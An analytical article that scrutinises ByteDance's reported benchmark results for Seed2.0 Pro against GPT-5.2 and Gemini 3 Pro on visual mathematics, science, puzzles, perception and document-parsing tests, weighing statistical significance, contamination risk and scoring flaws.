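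If results on the variants aren't independent, Seed2.0 Pro's 68.9 percent score is consistent with an accuracy on single variants anywhere from 68.9 to 96.9 percent. The low end applies if it missed all ten variants of each question it failed, and the high end if it missed just one. The 96 percent figure is therefore close to the top of the range. A rougher but more realistic estimate can be based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got about 46 percent of the variants right on the questions it didn't fully solve. If that also held for the newer models, accuracy on a single variant would be about 83 percent for Seed2.0 Pro, 84 percent for GPT-5.2 and 80 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

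### Science questions

Seed2.0 Pro has a weaker record in science, with three wins and four losses.

| Test | What the questions cover | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University subjects, with images | 85.4 | 83.7 | 87.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder version of MMMU | 78.2 | 79.5* | 81.0* |
| EMMA | Science and mathematics that require reasoning about the image | 72.0 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
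| PhyX | Physics problems set in pictured scenes | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| HiPhO | Physics olympiads | 74.1 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| SFE | Images from scientific research | 55.6 | 50.1 | 61.9 |
| XLRS-Bench | Very large aerial and satellite images | 54.6 | 49.9 | 51.7 |

A typical MMMU question shows a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a chart from an economics course, and the model usually has to choose among several answers. MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that a model can solve from the text alone, as *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) notes. It also increases the number of options to ten, and one of its two parts puts the whole question inside the image. ByteDance combined the scores on both parts.

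Seed2.0 Pro trails both rivals on MMMU-Pro. It is 1.3 points behind GPT-5.2, but that gap doesn't mean much because OpenAI got GPT-5.2's score at a higher reasoning effort. On the original MMMU, Seed2.0 Pro is 1.7 points ahead of GPT-5.2 and 1.6 behind Gemini 3 Pro.

The leads on EMMA and PhyX are no more convincing. At these scores, the 2.6-point lead over GPT-5.2 on EMMA would need about 2,400 questions to reach two standard errors, so it is borderline at best. The 0.6-point lead on PhyX would need about 45,000 questions. The 5.5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on EMMA is more substantial.

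HiPhO consists of 13 physics olympiads, and ByteDance put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. As in a real olympiad, a model can earn marks for the steps of its solution as well as the result. Seed2.0 Pro scored 15.8 points higher than Seed1.8, its largest improvement in the science group, but still trailed Claude Opus 4.5, which led with 81.8. Claude had the lowest score of the four large models on all five mathematics tests above, so HiPhO may depend more on long written derivations than on reading images.

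The science results suggest that Seed2.0 Pro does best when the answer is mostly in the picture. It is weaker when a question also requires a lot of outside knowledge, as in MMMU and probably SFE, where it trails Gemini 3 Pro by 6.3 points. This fits with ByteDance acknowledging that Gemini knows more obscure facts. The pattern isn't perfect, though, because GPT-5.2 trails Seed2.0 Pro on both tests.

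### Logic and physics puzzles

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 81.9 | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| VisuLogic | 47.4 | 37.0 | 39.0 |
| ZeroBench, main questions | 12.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| ZeroBench, sub-questions | 47.6 | 38.9 | 42.2 |
| VPCT | 76.0 | 56.0 | 90.0 |

LogicVista consists of multiple-choice puzzles like those in an aptitude test. The model might see a row of shapes that changes according to a rule and have to pick the next one. Seed2.0 Pro is first by 0.9 points. The test has a few hundred questions, but it would need roughly 15,000 to make a lead that small reliable.

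VisuLogic has similar puzzles, chosen because they are hard to put into words. A model that can describe a picture accurately still struggles if the solution depends on how a shape would look after folding or rotating it. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 8.4 points. About 280 questions would be enough to make that lead reliable, and VisuLogic has 1,000, so this is Seed2.0 Pro's clearest win among the puzzles.

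The smaller Seed2.0 models also did well on VisuLogic. Lite scored 47.3, practically the same as Pro, and even Mini beat both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with 40.4. Mini is much weaker than either of them on most reasoning tests, including LogicVista, where it scored 73.8. Something about how ByteDance trained the series seems to help with this kind of puzzle. It could be better handling of shapes or practice on similar questions. Either way, the VisuLogic lead isn't good evidence that Seed2.0 Pro is better at logic in general.

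Seed2.0 Pro's one-question lead on the main part of ZeroBench is meaningless, as the previous section showed. ZeroBench also has easier sub-questions about the steps that lead to each main answer, and Seed2.0 Pro leads by 5.4 points on these. This lead is more suggestive, but it would need nearly 700 sub-questions to be reliable, about twice as many as ZeroBench has.

VPCT, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, shows simple drawings of a ball above some ramps and three buckets. The model has to predict which bucket the ball will land in. Most people find this easy. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better, scoring 29. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90, 14 points more than Seed2.0 Pro. All the scores are whole numbers, which fits a test of 100 questions. If the test is that size, Gemini's lead is about 2.7 standard errors and is probably real, as is Seed2.0 Pro's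 20-point lead over GPT-5.2. ByteDance Seed's discussion of the puzzle results in the model card covers every test in this group except VPCT.

### Why did pictures help Seed and hurt Gemini?

The remaining puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Version 2 has much harder rules than version 1.

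Language models usually get the grids as text, with a digit for each color. ByteDance ran the test this way for its language table. For the image table, it gave the models the same text and also pictures of the grids. Comparing the two tables shows what the pictures added:

| Model | Version 1, text only | Version 1, text and images | Change | Version 2, text only | Version 2, text and images | Change |
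|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 85.4 | 88.8 | +3.4 | 37.5 | 43.3 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.9 | 93.1 | +3.2 | 57.5 | 54.4 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 69.4 | −15.6 | 31.1 | 21.5 | −9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 75.8 | −8.2 | 29.1 | 26.1 | −3.0 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 75.7 | 80.9 | +5.2 | 14.8 | 28.3 | +13.5 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 43.3 | 29.8 | −13.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

ByteDance noted that the extra images significantly improved Seed2.0's performance, but didn't mention that they lowered the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude and its own Mini model on both versions.

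Some of these changes may be due to chance. The public evaluation sets have 400 puzzles for version 1 and 120 for version 2. If ByteDance used those, Seed2.0 Pro's gains are 1.4 and 0.9 standard errors, while Lite's gain on version 2 is about 2.6. Gemini 3 Pro's drop on version 1 is more than five standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

It is odd that the pictures would do any harm, since the text already contains all their information and a model could ignore them. Perhaps Gemini 3 Pro relied on the pictures and misread some cells, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. ByteDance may also have chosen an image size or prompt that suited its own larger models, or set Gemini 3 Pro's image detail low.

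The image scores exaggerate Seed2.0 Pro's advantage over Gemini 3 Pro. On version 1, the lead is 19.4 points with images and 0.4 points without. Gemini 3 Pro does better without images, so its users could leave them out. With each model in its better format, Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 3.8 points on version 1 and 12.2 on version 2. GPT-5.2 beats both models in either format, and it leads Seed2.0 Pro by at least 11 points on version 2.

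### Could the models have seen the answers?

A model can do well on a public test because the questions and answers were in its training data. This can happen by accident, since developers train models on huge amounts of text and images from the web.

MathVista is especially vulnerable to contamination because its questions come mostly from datasets that were already public in 2023. Lu and colleagues kept the answers to 5,141 questions private to prevent this, but ByteDance used the other 1,000, whose answers anyone can download. Even without the exact questions, a developer could train on others from the same source datasets. Wang and colleagues raised this concern about older tests in 2024 and presented MathVision as mostly new to the models of the time. They also favored problems whose answers weren't on the same page. But MathVision has been public since then, so the models of 2026 may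 well have seen it.

MathCanvas has a milder version of the problem. Shi and colleagues drew the test questions and a set of 219,000 training problems from the same pool, and removed training problems that were too similar to the test. A model trained on that set wouldn't have seen the answers but would have had a lot of practice with this type of question. There is no evidence that ByteDance used the training set.

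DynaMath partly checks for memorization, because it changes the numbers in its questions, which usually makes a memorized answer wrong. Zou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept giving the memorized textbook value of 2π for the period of a wave, although the graph showed a different one. Seed2.0 Pro improved on Seed1.8 by 7.4 points on DynaMath and by 7.5 on MathVision. If the MathVision gain had come mainly from leaked answers, the DynaMath score probably wouldn't have risen by as much. The check isn't conclusive, since Zou and colleagues also released their dataset, and ByteDance didn't say whether it generated new variants of the questions.

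The biggest jump over Seed1.8 was on MathKangaroo, from 73.8 to 90.5. The contest took place in spring 2025, many months before ByteDance released either model, so the problems could have been in the training data of both. The jump could also be because Seed2.0 Pro is better at reading questions that are part of an image.

Parts of MathVista have probably leaked into all three companies' training data, but nothing in the tables suggests that this helped ByteDance more than Google, whose model got the same score. A cleaner comparison would need private questions. *MathSight* (2025) describes such a test, with university-level problems from documents that had never been public, but ByteDance's table doesn't include it.

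### How newer models score

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have since passed Seed2.0 Pro on MathVision by small margins. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 0.2 points is negligible, and GPT-5.4's lead of 1.8 points is just over two standard errors. The April version of Lite also passed Pro, scoring 89.8, according to ByteDance Seed's later results page.

The newer models have larger leads on HiPhO, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 84.3, compared with Seed2.0 Pro's 74.1. ByteDance quickly closed most of the gap, with the April Lite scoring 83.8. Scores on MMMU-Pro have hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.2, slightly below GPT-5.2's 79.5, which ByteDance copied from OpenAI. The GPT-5.4 score has no star, so ByteDance presumably measured it itself, and the small drop may reflect a difference in testing.

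*Beyond Benchmarks* reports MathKangaroo scores from outside ByteDance. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5.5 scored 94.9 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 92.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.4. Seed2.0 Pro's 90.5 would fall between the last two if ByteDance used the same test. The paper also gives a reason not to be too impressed by any of these scores. The same models get nearly perfect scores on text-only competitions that people find much harder, but they still make mistakes on Kangaroo problems that a person would solve by looking, possibly because they try to turn the picture into words first.

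## Visual perception, counting and spatial judgement

Seed2.0 Pro has its widest leads on tests of whether a model can report what is in a picture, including VLMsAreBiased, VLMsAreBlind and BabyVision. In its launch post, ByteDance Seed described the model's scores on these three as industry-leading and as a sign of "accurate and reliable perception". But the model gets about 39 percent of BabyVision's questions wrong, compared with 6 percent for adults, which is hard to reconcile with "reliable".

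| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed1.8 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMsAreBiased | 77.4 | 28.0 | 50.6* | 62.0 | 93.8 (leg counting only) |
| VLMsAreBlind | 98.6 | 84.2 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 100 (assumed) |
| BabyVision | 60.6 | 37.4 | 49.7* | 30.2 | 94.1 |
| VisFactor | 36.8 | 33.6 | 45.8 | 20.4 | – |
| RealWorldQA | 86.0 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 78.0 | – |

### How many legs does a five-legged puma have?

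Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, so that a model that answers from memory will be wrong. For example, they added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removed a piece from a chessboard and redrew optical illusions so that the textbook answer was false. Another group of pictures shows grids in which a single cell breaks the pattern of its neighbors, and these don't depend on outside knowledge. The test has 464 different pictures, each in three sizes.

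For the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues had a language model list 100 well-known animals and an image generator draw each one from the side, then add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91, including a puma with five legs. The model under test receives the puma picture and the question "How many legs does this animal have?" If it answers four, Vo and colleagues count the answer as wrong and also as biased, because pumas normally have four legs.

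Five leading models from the first half of 2025 all counted correctly on ordinary pictures. On the altered animals, they were right only 2 percent of the time and gave the usual number of legs 94 percent of the time. Their average over the whole test was 17 percent, but even that overstates their ability. Half of the optical illusions are in their original form, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores 50 percent on them.

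People did much better, but Vo and colleagues tested them only on the animals. Participants counted the legs correctly 94 percent of the time when they saw an altered picture for two seconds, and 50 percent of the time when they saw it for a fifth of a second. The full test has no human score to compare with Seed2.0 Pro's 77.4.

The models seem to make these mistakes even when their image components detect the relevant details. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numerical codes from a small open model's image component. The classifier could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95 percent of the time, but the complete model did no better than chance and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The codes contained information about the fifth leg, but the language part of the model relied on prior knowledge instead. If larger models work the same way,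 VLMsAreBiased mostly measures whether a model uses the image when it conflicts with prior knowledge.

GPT-5.2's score of 28.0 is probably about right, though it looks suspiciously low for such a capable model. Vo and colleagues got a similar score, 30.7, for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model.

Gemini 3 Pro's VLMsAreBiased score of 50.6 is more doubtful. ByteDance Seed took it from a technical report, and later reported 66.1 for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Flash scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro on BabyVision, so it is unlikely to have much better vision, and the two VLMsAreBiased scores may come from different test setups. If Gemini 3 Pro matched Flash under ByteDance's setup, Seed2.0 Pro's lead would shrink from 27 points to 11.

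### Simple shapes and puzzles for children

The pictures in VLMsAreBlind are much plainer. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, wrote programs that draw lines, circles, squares and grids. In the seven tasks, a model has to:

- count how many times two lines cross
- tell whether two circles touch or overlap
- name the circled letter in a word
- count overlapping shapes
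- count squares nested inside each other
- count the rows and columns of a grid
- count the paths between two stations on a simple subway map.

Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58 percent. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100 percent but didn't test any.

This test is now barely useful for comparing the best models. Seed2.0 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both score above 97, and even Seed2.0 Mini scores 93.1. GPT-5.2 is the exception, with 84.2.

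BabyVision is harder. To build it, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) picked about 100 example pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. They then searched the web for similar ones and dropped any that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer. The set has 388 questions of 22 types. In one question, three tangled lines lead from pieces of trash to colored bins, and the model has to work out which piece goes in which bin. Others involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, or counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden.

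Sixteen adults took the full test and averaged 94.1. Chen and colleagues gave children aged 3 to 12 only 20 of the questions. On those, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points lower than six-year-olds. Seed2.0 Pro's score of 60.6 is from the full test, so it can't be matched to an age group.

Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 10.9 points, or about three standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. ByteDance also seems to have treated its competitors fairly here. It copied Gemini 3 Pro's score of 49.7 from Chen and colleagues, who got 34.4 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. ByteDance's own score for GPT-5.2 is three points higher than theirs.

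Seed2.0 Pro scores 16 points higher than Seed1.8 on VisFactor but trails Gemini 3 Pro by nine. The benchmark comes from *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), which adapts 20 visual tests from a set that psychologists published in 1976 to measure separate mental abilities. In one test, the test-taker finds a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. In another, they work out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper. ByteDance gave the 20 tests equal weight. BabyVision tests rather similar skills and also has paper-folding questions, but Seed2.0 Pro beats Gemini 3 Pro on it.

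RealWorldQA uses everyday photographs, many of them taken from cars. Seed2.0 Pro's 1.3-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too small to mean much on a test with fewer than 800 questions.

### General questions about pictures

ByteDance has nine tests in this group. Seed2.0 Pro beats GPT-5.2 on all of them, but it is barely ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Test | What it covers | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
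|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | Facts about what is pictured | 71.4 | 54.1 | 69.7 |
| WorldVQA | Naming what is pictured | 49.9 | 26.3 | 47.5 |
| HallusionBench | Misleading or edited images | 68.0 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| MMStar | Questions that can't be answered without the image | 83.0 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| MUIRBench | Several images at once | 81.8 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| MTVQA | Text in pictures, in several languages | 51.1 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
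| VibeEval | Open-ended questions | 81.4 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| MME-CC | Visual reasoning | 57.0 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| ViVerBench | Checking whether a visual result is correct | 75.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by more than three points only on MUIRBench and VibeEval. VibeEval is the least objective of the nine benchmarks, since a judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 and ByteDance converted the ratings to a 100-point scale. The gaps on MMStar and MME-CC are a tenth of a point.

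GPT-5.2's worst results are on SimpleVQA and WorldVQA, where a model has to recognize a particular thing, not just describe it. Seed2.0 Pro narrowly beats Gemini 3 Pro on both, which is a bit surprising because ByteDance acknowledged that Gemini does better on obscure facts. SimpleVQA has questions in both Chinese and English, which may help a model built mainly for Chinese users.

### Counting, pointing and depth

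| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC-147 (average error, lower is better) | 11.3 | 21.1 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| CountBench | 95.5 | 91.2 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Point-Bench | 81.4 | – | 85.5* | 76.5 |
| RefSpatialBench | 72.6 | 25.5 | 65.5* | 56.3 |
| DA-2K | 92.3 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 90.7 |
| MMSIBench | 32.5 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| BLINK | 79.5 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
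| TreeBench | 64.7 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 58.5 |
| All-Angles | 72.1 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| ERQA | 68.5 | 59.8 | 70.5* | 58.8 |

FSC-147 consists of photographs of many similar objects, such as a flock of birds or a tray of eggs. An exact count is often unrealistic, so the score is the mean absolute error:

(1/*n*) × Σ |model's count − true count|,

where *n* is the number of photographs. If a photo shows 50 birds and the model answers 60, the error for that photo is 10. Seed2.0 Pro is off by 11.3 objects on average, about half of GPT-5.2's error.

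Seed2.0 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is much less reliable. The standard FSC-147 test set has 1,190 photos, so a difference of 0.8 objects per photo adds up to about 950 objects. Some photos in FSC-147 show more than a thousand objects, and a bad guess on one of them could account for the whole gap.

CountBench pictures show two to ten objects. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 1.8 points, or about ten of the 540 pictures, which could be luck. Seed2.0 Pro also scored slightly below its predecessor. These two tests suggest that Seed2.0 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro count ordinary objects about equally well, so better counting can't be the main reason for their large gap on VLMsAreBiased.

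In Point-Bench, the model gets an instruction such as "point to the handle of the cup" and must give the coordinates of the right spot. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 4.1 points. With about 1,000 tasks, that is roughly 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably a real advantage. RefSpatialBench also tests pointing, but its instructions describe a position relative to other objects, such as the free space behind a particular box. Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points on this test, but with fewer than 300 tasks, the lead is of borderline statistical significance. GPT-5.2 is far behind both models.

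DA-2K tests depth perception by marking two points in a picture and asking the model which is nearer the camera. Guessing would score 50 percent. With around 2,000 pairs of points, Seed2.0 Pro's ten-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be luck, but Seed1.8 already had most of that lead, with a score of 90.7. ByteDance also had some advantage because researchers from its subsidiary TikTok helped create DA-2K. Google has the same advantage on ERQA, which its robotics team built to test the visual reasoning that robots need. Gemini 3 Pro leads there by only two points on 400 questions, which could easily be luck.

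MMSIBench asks about the layout of a scene that the model sees in several separate images. A model might have to work out which way the photographer turned between two shots, for instance. The questions are multiple choice, and ByteDance Seed scored them with what it calls the circular strategy. The tester repeats each question with the answer options rotated, so the correct answer moves from A to B to C to D. The model gets credit only if it is right every time. Random guessing would succeed on a quarter of ordinary four-option questions, but all four versions would come out right only

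(1/4)^4 ≈ 0.4 percent

of the time. The rivals' scores of about 26 are therefore well above chance, even though they look like the result of guessing. Seed2.0 Pro's 6.4-point lead is about three standard errors on 1,000 questions.

All-Angles tests models on views of the same scene from several cameras. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 1.4 points, about one standard error, so the three models are practically level. BLINK collects basic visual tasks, such as matching points between two photographs. Seed2.0 Pro's lead of 2.4 points over Gemini 3 Pro is of borderline significance, and the model still scores far below the 95.7 that Chen and colleagues report for humans. On TreeBench, which tests finding small details in crowded pictures, there is another two-point gap that could be due to chance.

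### Scores of the newer models

The results page has later scores for five of these tests:

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | Seed2.0 Lite, April version | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMsAreBiased | 77.4 | 80.6 | 42.8 | 73.5 |
| BabyVision | 60.6 | 64.7 | 53.4 | 54.4 |
| SimpleVQA | 71.4 | 72.7 | 56.0 | 70.5 |
| WorldVQA | 49.9 | 50.2 | 30.2 | 44.4 |
| ERQA | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 70.8 |

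The April Lite leads on all five benchmarks, so ByteDance kept its advantage in perception for longer than its advantage in visual mathematics. But the gaps narrowed quickly. On BabyVision, Seed2.0 Pro was 23 points ahead of GPT-5.2 and is seven ahead of GPT-5.4. On VLMsAreBiased, its lead over Google fell from 27 points to four. The three sizes of each picture are nearly identical, and counting them as one makes the four-point lead about 1.4 standard errors.

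### Better sight or more practice?

Seed2.0 Pro may lead because it has better visual perception, or because ByteDance trained it on tasks like the ones in these tests. These explanations overlap, because training on a specific task can also improve a general skill.

Better visual perception is a convincing explanation for Seed2.0 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2. Seed2.0 Pro is ahead on every test in this section for which both models have scores, including tests as different as judging depth and estimating crowd size. ByteDance is unlikely to have trained specifically for all of them.

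The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is harder to explain. If Seed2.0 Pro simply had better visual perception, it should also beat Gemini 3 Pro on VisFactor and Point-Bench. Seed2.0 Pro is also 49 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on VLMsAreBiased but level with it on HallusionBench, which by Vo and colleagues' count includes 181 images edited to contradict common knowledge, much like those in VLMsAreBiased. If Seed2.0 Pro generally relied on the image over memory, it should have a bigger lead on HallusionBench, although the comparison is imperfect because that benchmark also has unedited images and its yes-or-no questions are easier to guess.

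ByteDance's older Seed1.8 scored 62.0 on VLMsAreBiased, above both rivals, although it was behind both on VisFactor, BabyVision and RealWorldQA. Seed2.0 Mini, the smallest ByteDance model, also beat both rivals on VLMsAreBiased, with 58.4. Since even Mini has this advantage, it probably comes from something specific in ByteDance's training, as with the VisuLogic puzzles. Small size can't be the main cause, because Seed2.0 Pro beat Mini by 19 points. It could still play a part, since Vo and colleagues found that larger open models fell back on memorized answers more often than smaller ones.

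Training in pointing is a plausible explanation. Vo and colleagues tested Moondream-2B, a tiny model that counts objects by marking each one's position. It got 74 percent of the altered animals right and 33 percent on the whole test, while the best of the five leading models got 20 percent overall. A model that has to locate each leg is less likely to answer from memory. GPT-5.2's very low score on RefSpatialBench fits this explanation, because it suggests that OpenAI put less work into pointing than ByteDance and Google did. Such training would be a legitimate way to improve, and it would also help users outside the test.

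ByteDance may also have trained on altered pictures like those in the test. Vo and colleagues published their data and code in 2025, well before ByteDance released Seed1.8, but there is no direct evidence that ByteDance used them. The gain on BabyVision is harder to explain this way, because Chen and colleagues published that test only about a month before the Seed2.0 launch. When they trained a small open model on 1,400 similar puzzles, its score rose by 4.8 points, from 13.1 to 17.9. Seed2.0 Pro scored 30.4 points higher than Seed1.8. A large company could collect far more puzzles, but a last-minute attempt to train for BabyVision probably wouldn't produce a gain of that size.

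ByteDance could help show whether better sight or practice explains Seed2.0 Pro's gain by breaking down its BabyVision score by category. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, practice improved every category except visual tracking, which got slightly worse. Tracking includes mazes and tangled lines, and it was also Seed1.8's weakest category, at 15.7 percent against Gemini 3 Pro's 43.4. A large improvement in tracking would suggest that Seed2.0 Pro sees better, but practice would be the more likely cause if nearly all of the gain came from other categories.

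For VLMsAreBiased, the most useful check would be a new set of altered objects from categories the test doesn't cover, such as clocks with 13 hours or hands with six fingers. A model that had learned to examine images carefully should score about as well on these, while one that had been trained on altered logos and animals would probably score worse. Seed2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered pictures would also help, because every mammal in the leg-counting questions has five legs. A model that had learned to answer "five" for any mammal would get all of those questions right but miscount the legs of an ordinary dog.

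## Documents, tables and charts

ByteDance prioritized documents because its business customers mostly use its models to process unstructured information, which isn't already organized in a database. Examples in the model card include analyzing user feedback and writing a report from several sources. The next largest uses are education, content creation, and search and recommendation.

The usage data are limited because customers shared them through a voluntary incentive program, which companies with confidential documents were probably less likely to join. Internet companies account for the vast majority of the traffic, while manufacturing, the car industry and communications each account for less than 1 percent. ByteDance suggested that this might be because its earlier models weren't good enough for those industries. The figures show what customers did with the earlier models, which may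 not be what they would want from better ones.

Much of this material is plain text, while the public tests in this section use images of pages and charts. In ByteDance's in-house test, which is closer to the business use, models extract specific details from meeting records, contracts and legal texts. Seed2.0 Pro leads with 52.0, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 50.1, Gemini 3 Pro with 49.0 and GPT-5.2 with 44.7.

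On the public tests, Seed2.0 Pro is usually close to Gemini 3 Pro (a star marks a copied score):

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (error, lower is better) | 0.099 | 0.143* | 0.115* | 0.106 |
| OCRBench v2 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 52.6 |
| ChartQAPro | 71.2 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 63.0 |
| CharXiv, descriptive questions | 93.5 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 88.0 |
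| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 80.5 | 82.1* | 81.4* | 71.4 |
| DUDE | 72.4 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| MMLongBench | 74.8 | – | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| LongDocURL | 74.7 | – | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 61.4 | – | 59.5 | 57.0 |

### Turning a page into text

OmniDocBench 1.5 tests document parsing, which means converting an image of a page into text that a computer can search and edit. For each of 1,355 pages, the model has to return everything on the page in the right order, including tables and formulas. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes the scoring procedure for the next version of the test. The scoring program converts the output to Markdown, a simple text format, and pairs each block of text, table or formula with its counterpart in the correct answer. It then measures how much the two differ.

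ByteDance reported this difference as a normalized edit distance:

edit distance = (smallest number of single-character changes) / (length of the longer text).

A change can be an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. Suppose an invoice contains the line "Total due: $1,250", which has 17 characters including spaces. If a model writes "Total due: $7,250", one substitution corrects it, so the distance is 1/17 ≈ 0.059. A perfect copy scores 0, and a completely wrong one scores 1.

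If the model instead writes "Total due: $1250", the penalty for the missing comma is also 0.059. The first mistake could lead someone to pay $6,000 too much, while the second is harmless. *Infinity Parser* (2025) points out that edit distance can penalize valid variations and miss serious errors of meaning. A rival test, olmOCR-Bench, instead checks simple facts about each page.

Seed2.0 Pro had an error score of 0.099, about 14 percent lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.115 and 31 percent lower than GPT-5.2's 0.143. ByteDance copied the scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the three models may not have had the same instructions or image settings. Seed1.8 and the small Seed2.0 Mini, which scored 0.110, also beat Gemini 3 Pro.

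ByteDance's score of 0.099 probably covers tables, formulas and reading order, which are harder than plain text, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model gets a tenth of the characters wrong. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), a paper on a specialized document model, reports distances for text alone of 0.064 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.114 for GPT-5.2, on a slightly newer version of the test.

### Problems with OmniDocBench

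MinerU2.5-Pro introduced that newer version, 1.6, because of two faults in version 1.5. One is in how the scoring program pairs blocks. If the correct answer has a three-line formula as one block and a model returns the same formula as three, its score for the formula can drop from full marks to almost zero. A model can also get no credit for text that it lays out as a table, even if every word is right.

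Correcting the pairing raised Gemini 3 Pro's score substantially, so its deficit on version 1.5 may be partly due to how it divides up a page rather than how well it reads. The corrected results don't include Seed2.0 Pro, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain after the correction. On version 1.6, Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scores 86.5 (higher is better).

The other fault is that version 1.5 has almost no hard pages, so the best models get nearly the same score. In the MinerU2.5-Pro comparison, the top three models, all small and specialized, are within half a point of each other on the version 1.5 pages. Version 1.6 adds 296 difficult pages to separate the best models.

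High scores on this test may also be weak evidence of how well a model handles other documents. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, a 2026 paper, introduces PureDocBench, whose 1,475 pages are newly generated to reduce the risk that models saw them in training. The paper covers 58 models, not including Seed2.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, and the best scores only 79.7. GLM-OCR, a specialized model, beats Gemini 3 Pro on OmniDocBench 1.6 with about 95, but it scores 63 on PureDocBench, seven points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that some specialized models have become very good specifically at the kind of page in OmniDocBench.

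### An outside test with a different result

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested all three models on document parsing in *MDPBench*. They collected 850 digital pages in 17 languages, then printed each page or displayed it on a screen, and photographed it three times. Some photos have glare, shadows, creased paper or an odd camera angle. Each page's score is the average of its scores for text, tables and formulas, out of 100.

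| Model | All public pages | Digital | Photographed | English | Simplified Chinese | Private pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 85.1 | 89.8 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 74.2 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 74.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro is 12 points ahead of Seed2.0 Pro overall, whereas Seed2.0 Pro was ahead in ByteDance's OmniDocBench result. Gemini 3 Pro may have had a small advantage, because Li and colleagues used it to draft the answer key for some parts of pages on which three other models disagreed. People then checked and corrected the drafts, so this is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

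Seed2.0 Pro beats GPT-5.2 overall but trails it by 6.7 points on digital pages. The public set has about 680 such pages, so the gap is more than three standard errors even if scores vary as much as possible from page to page. The result is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's table, where Seed2.0 Pro makes 31 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.2. The mix of languages may partly explain the discrepancy, since OmniDocBench has only English and Chinese pages. Seed2.0 Pro may also have returned tables or formulas in a form that the scoring program handled badly.

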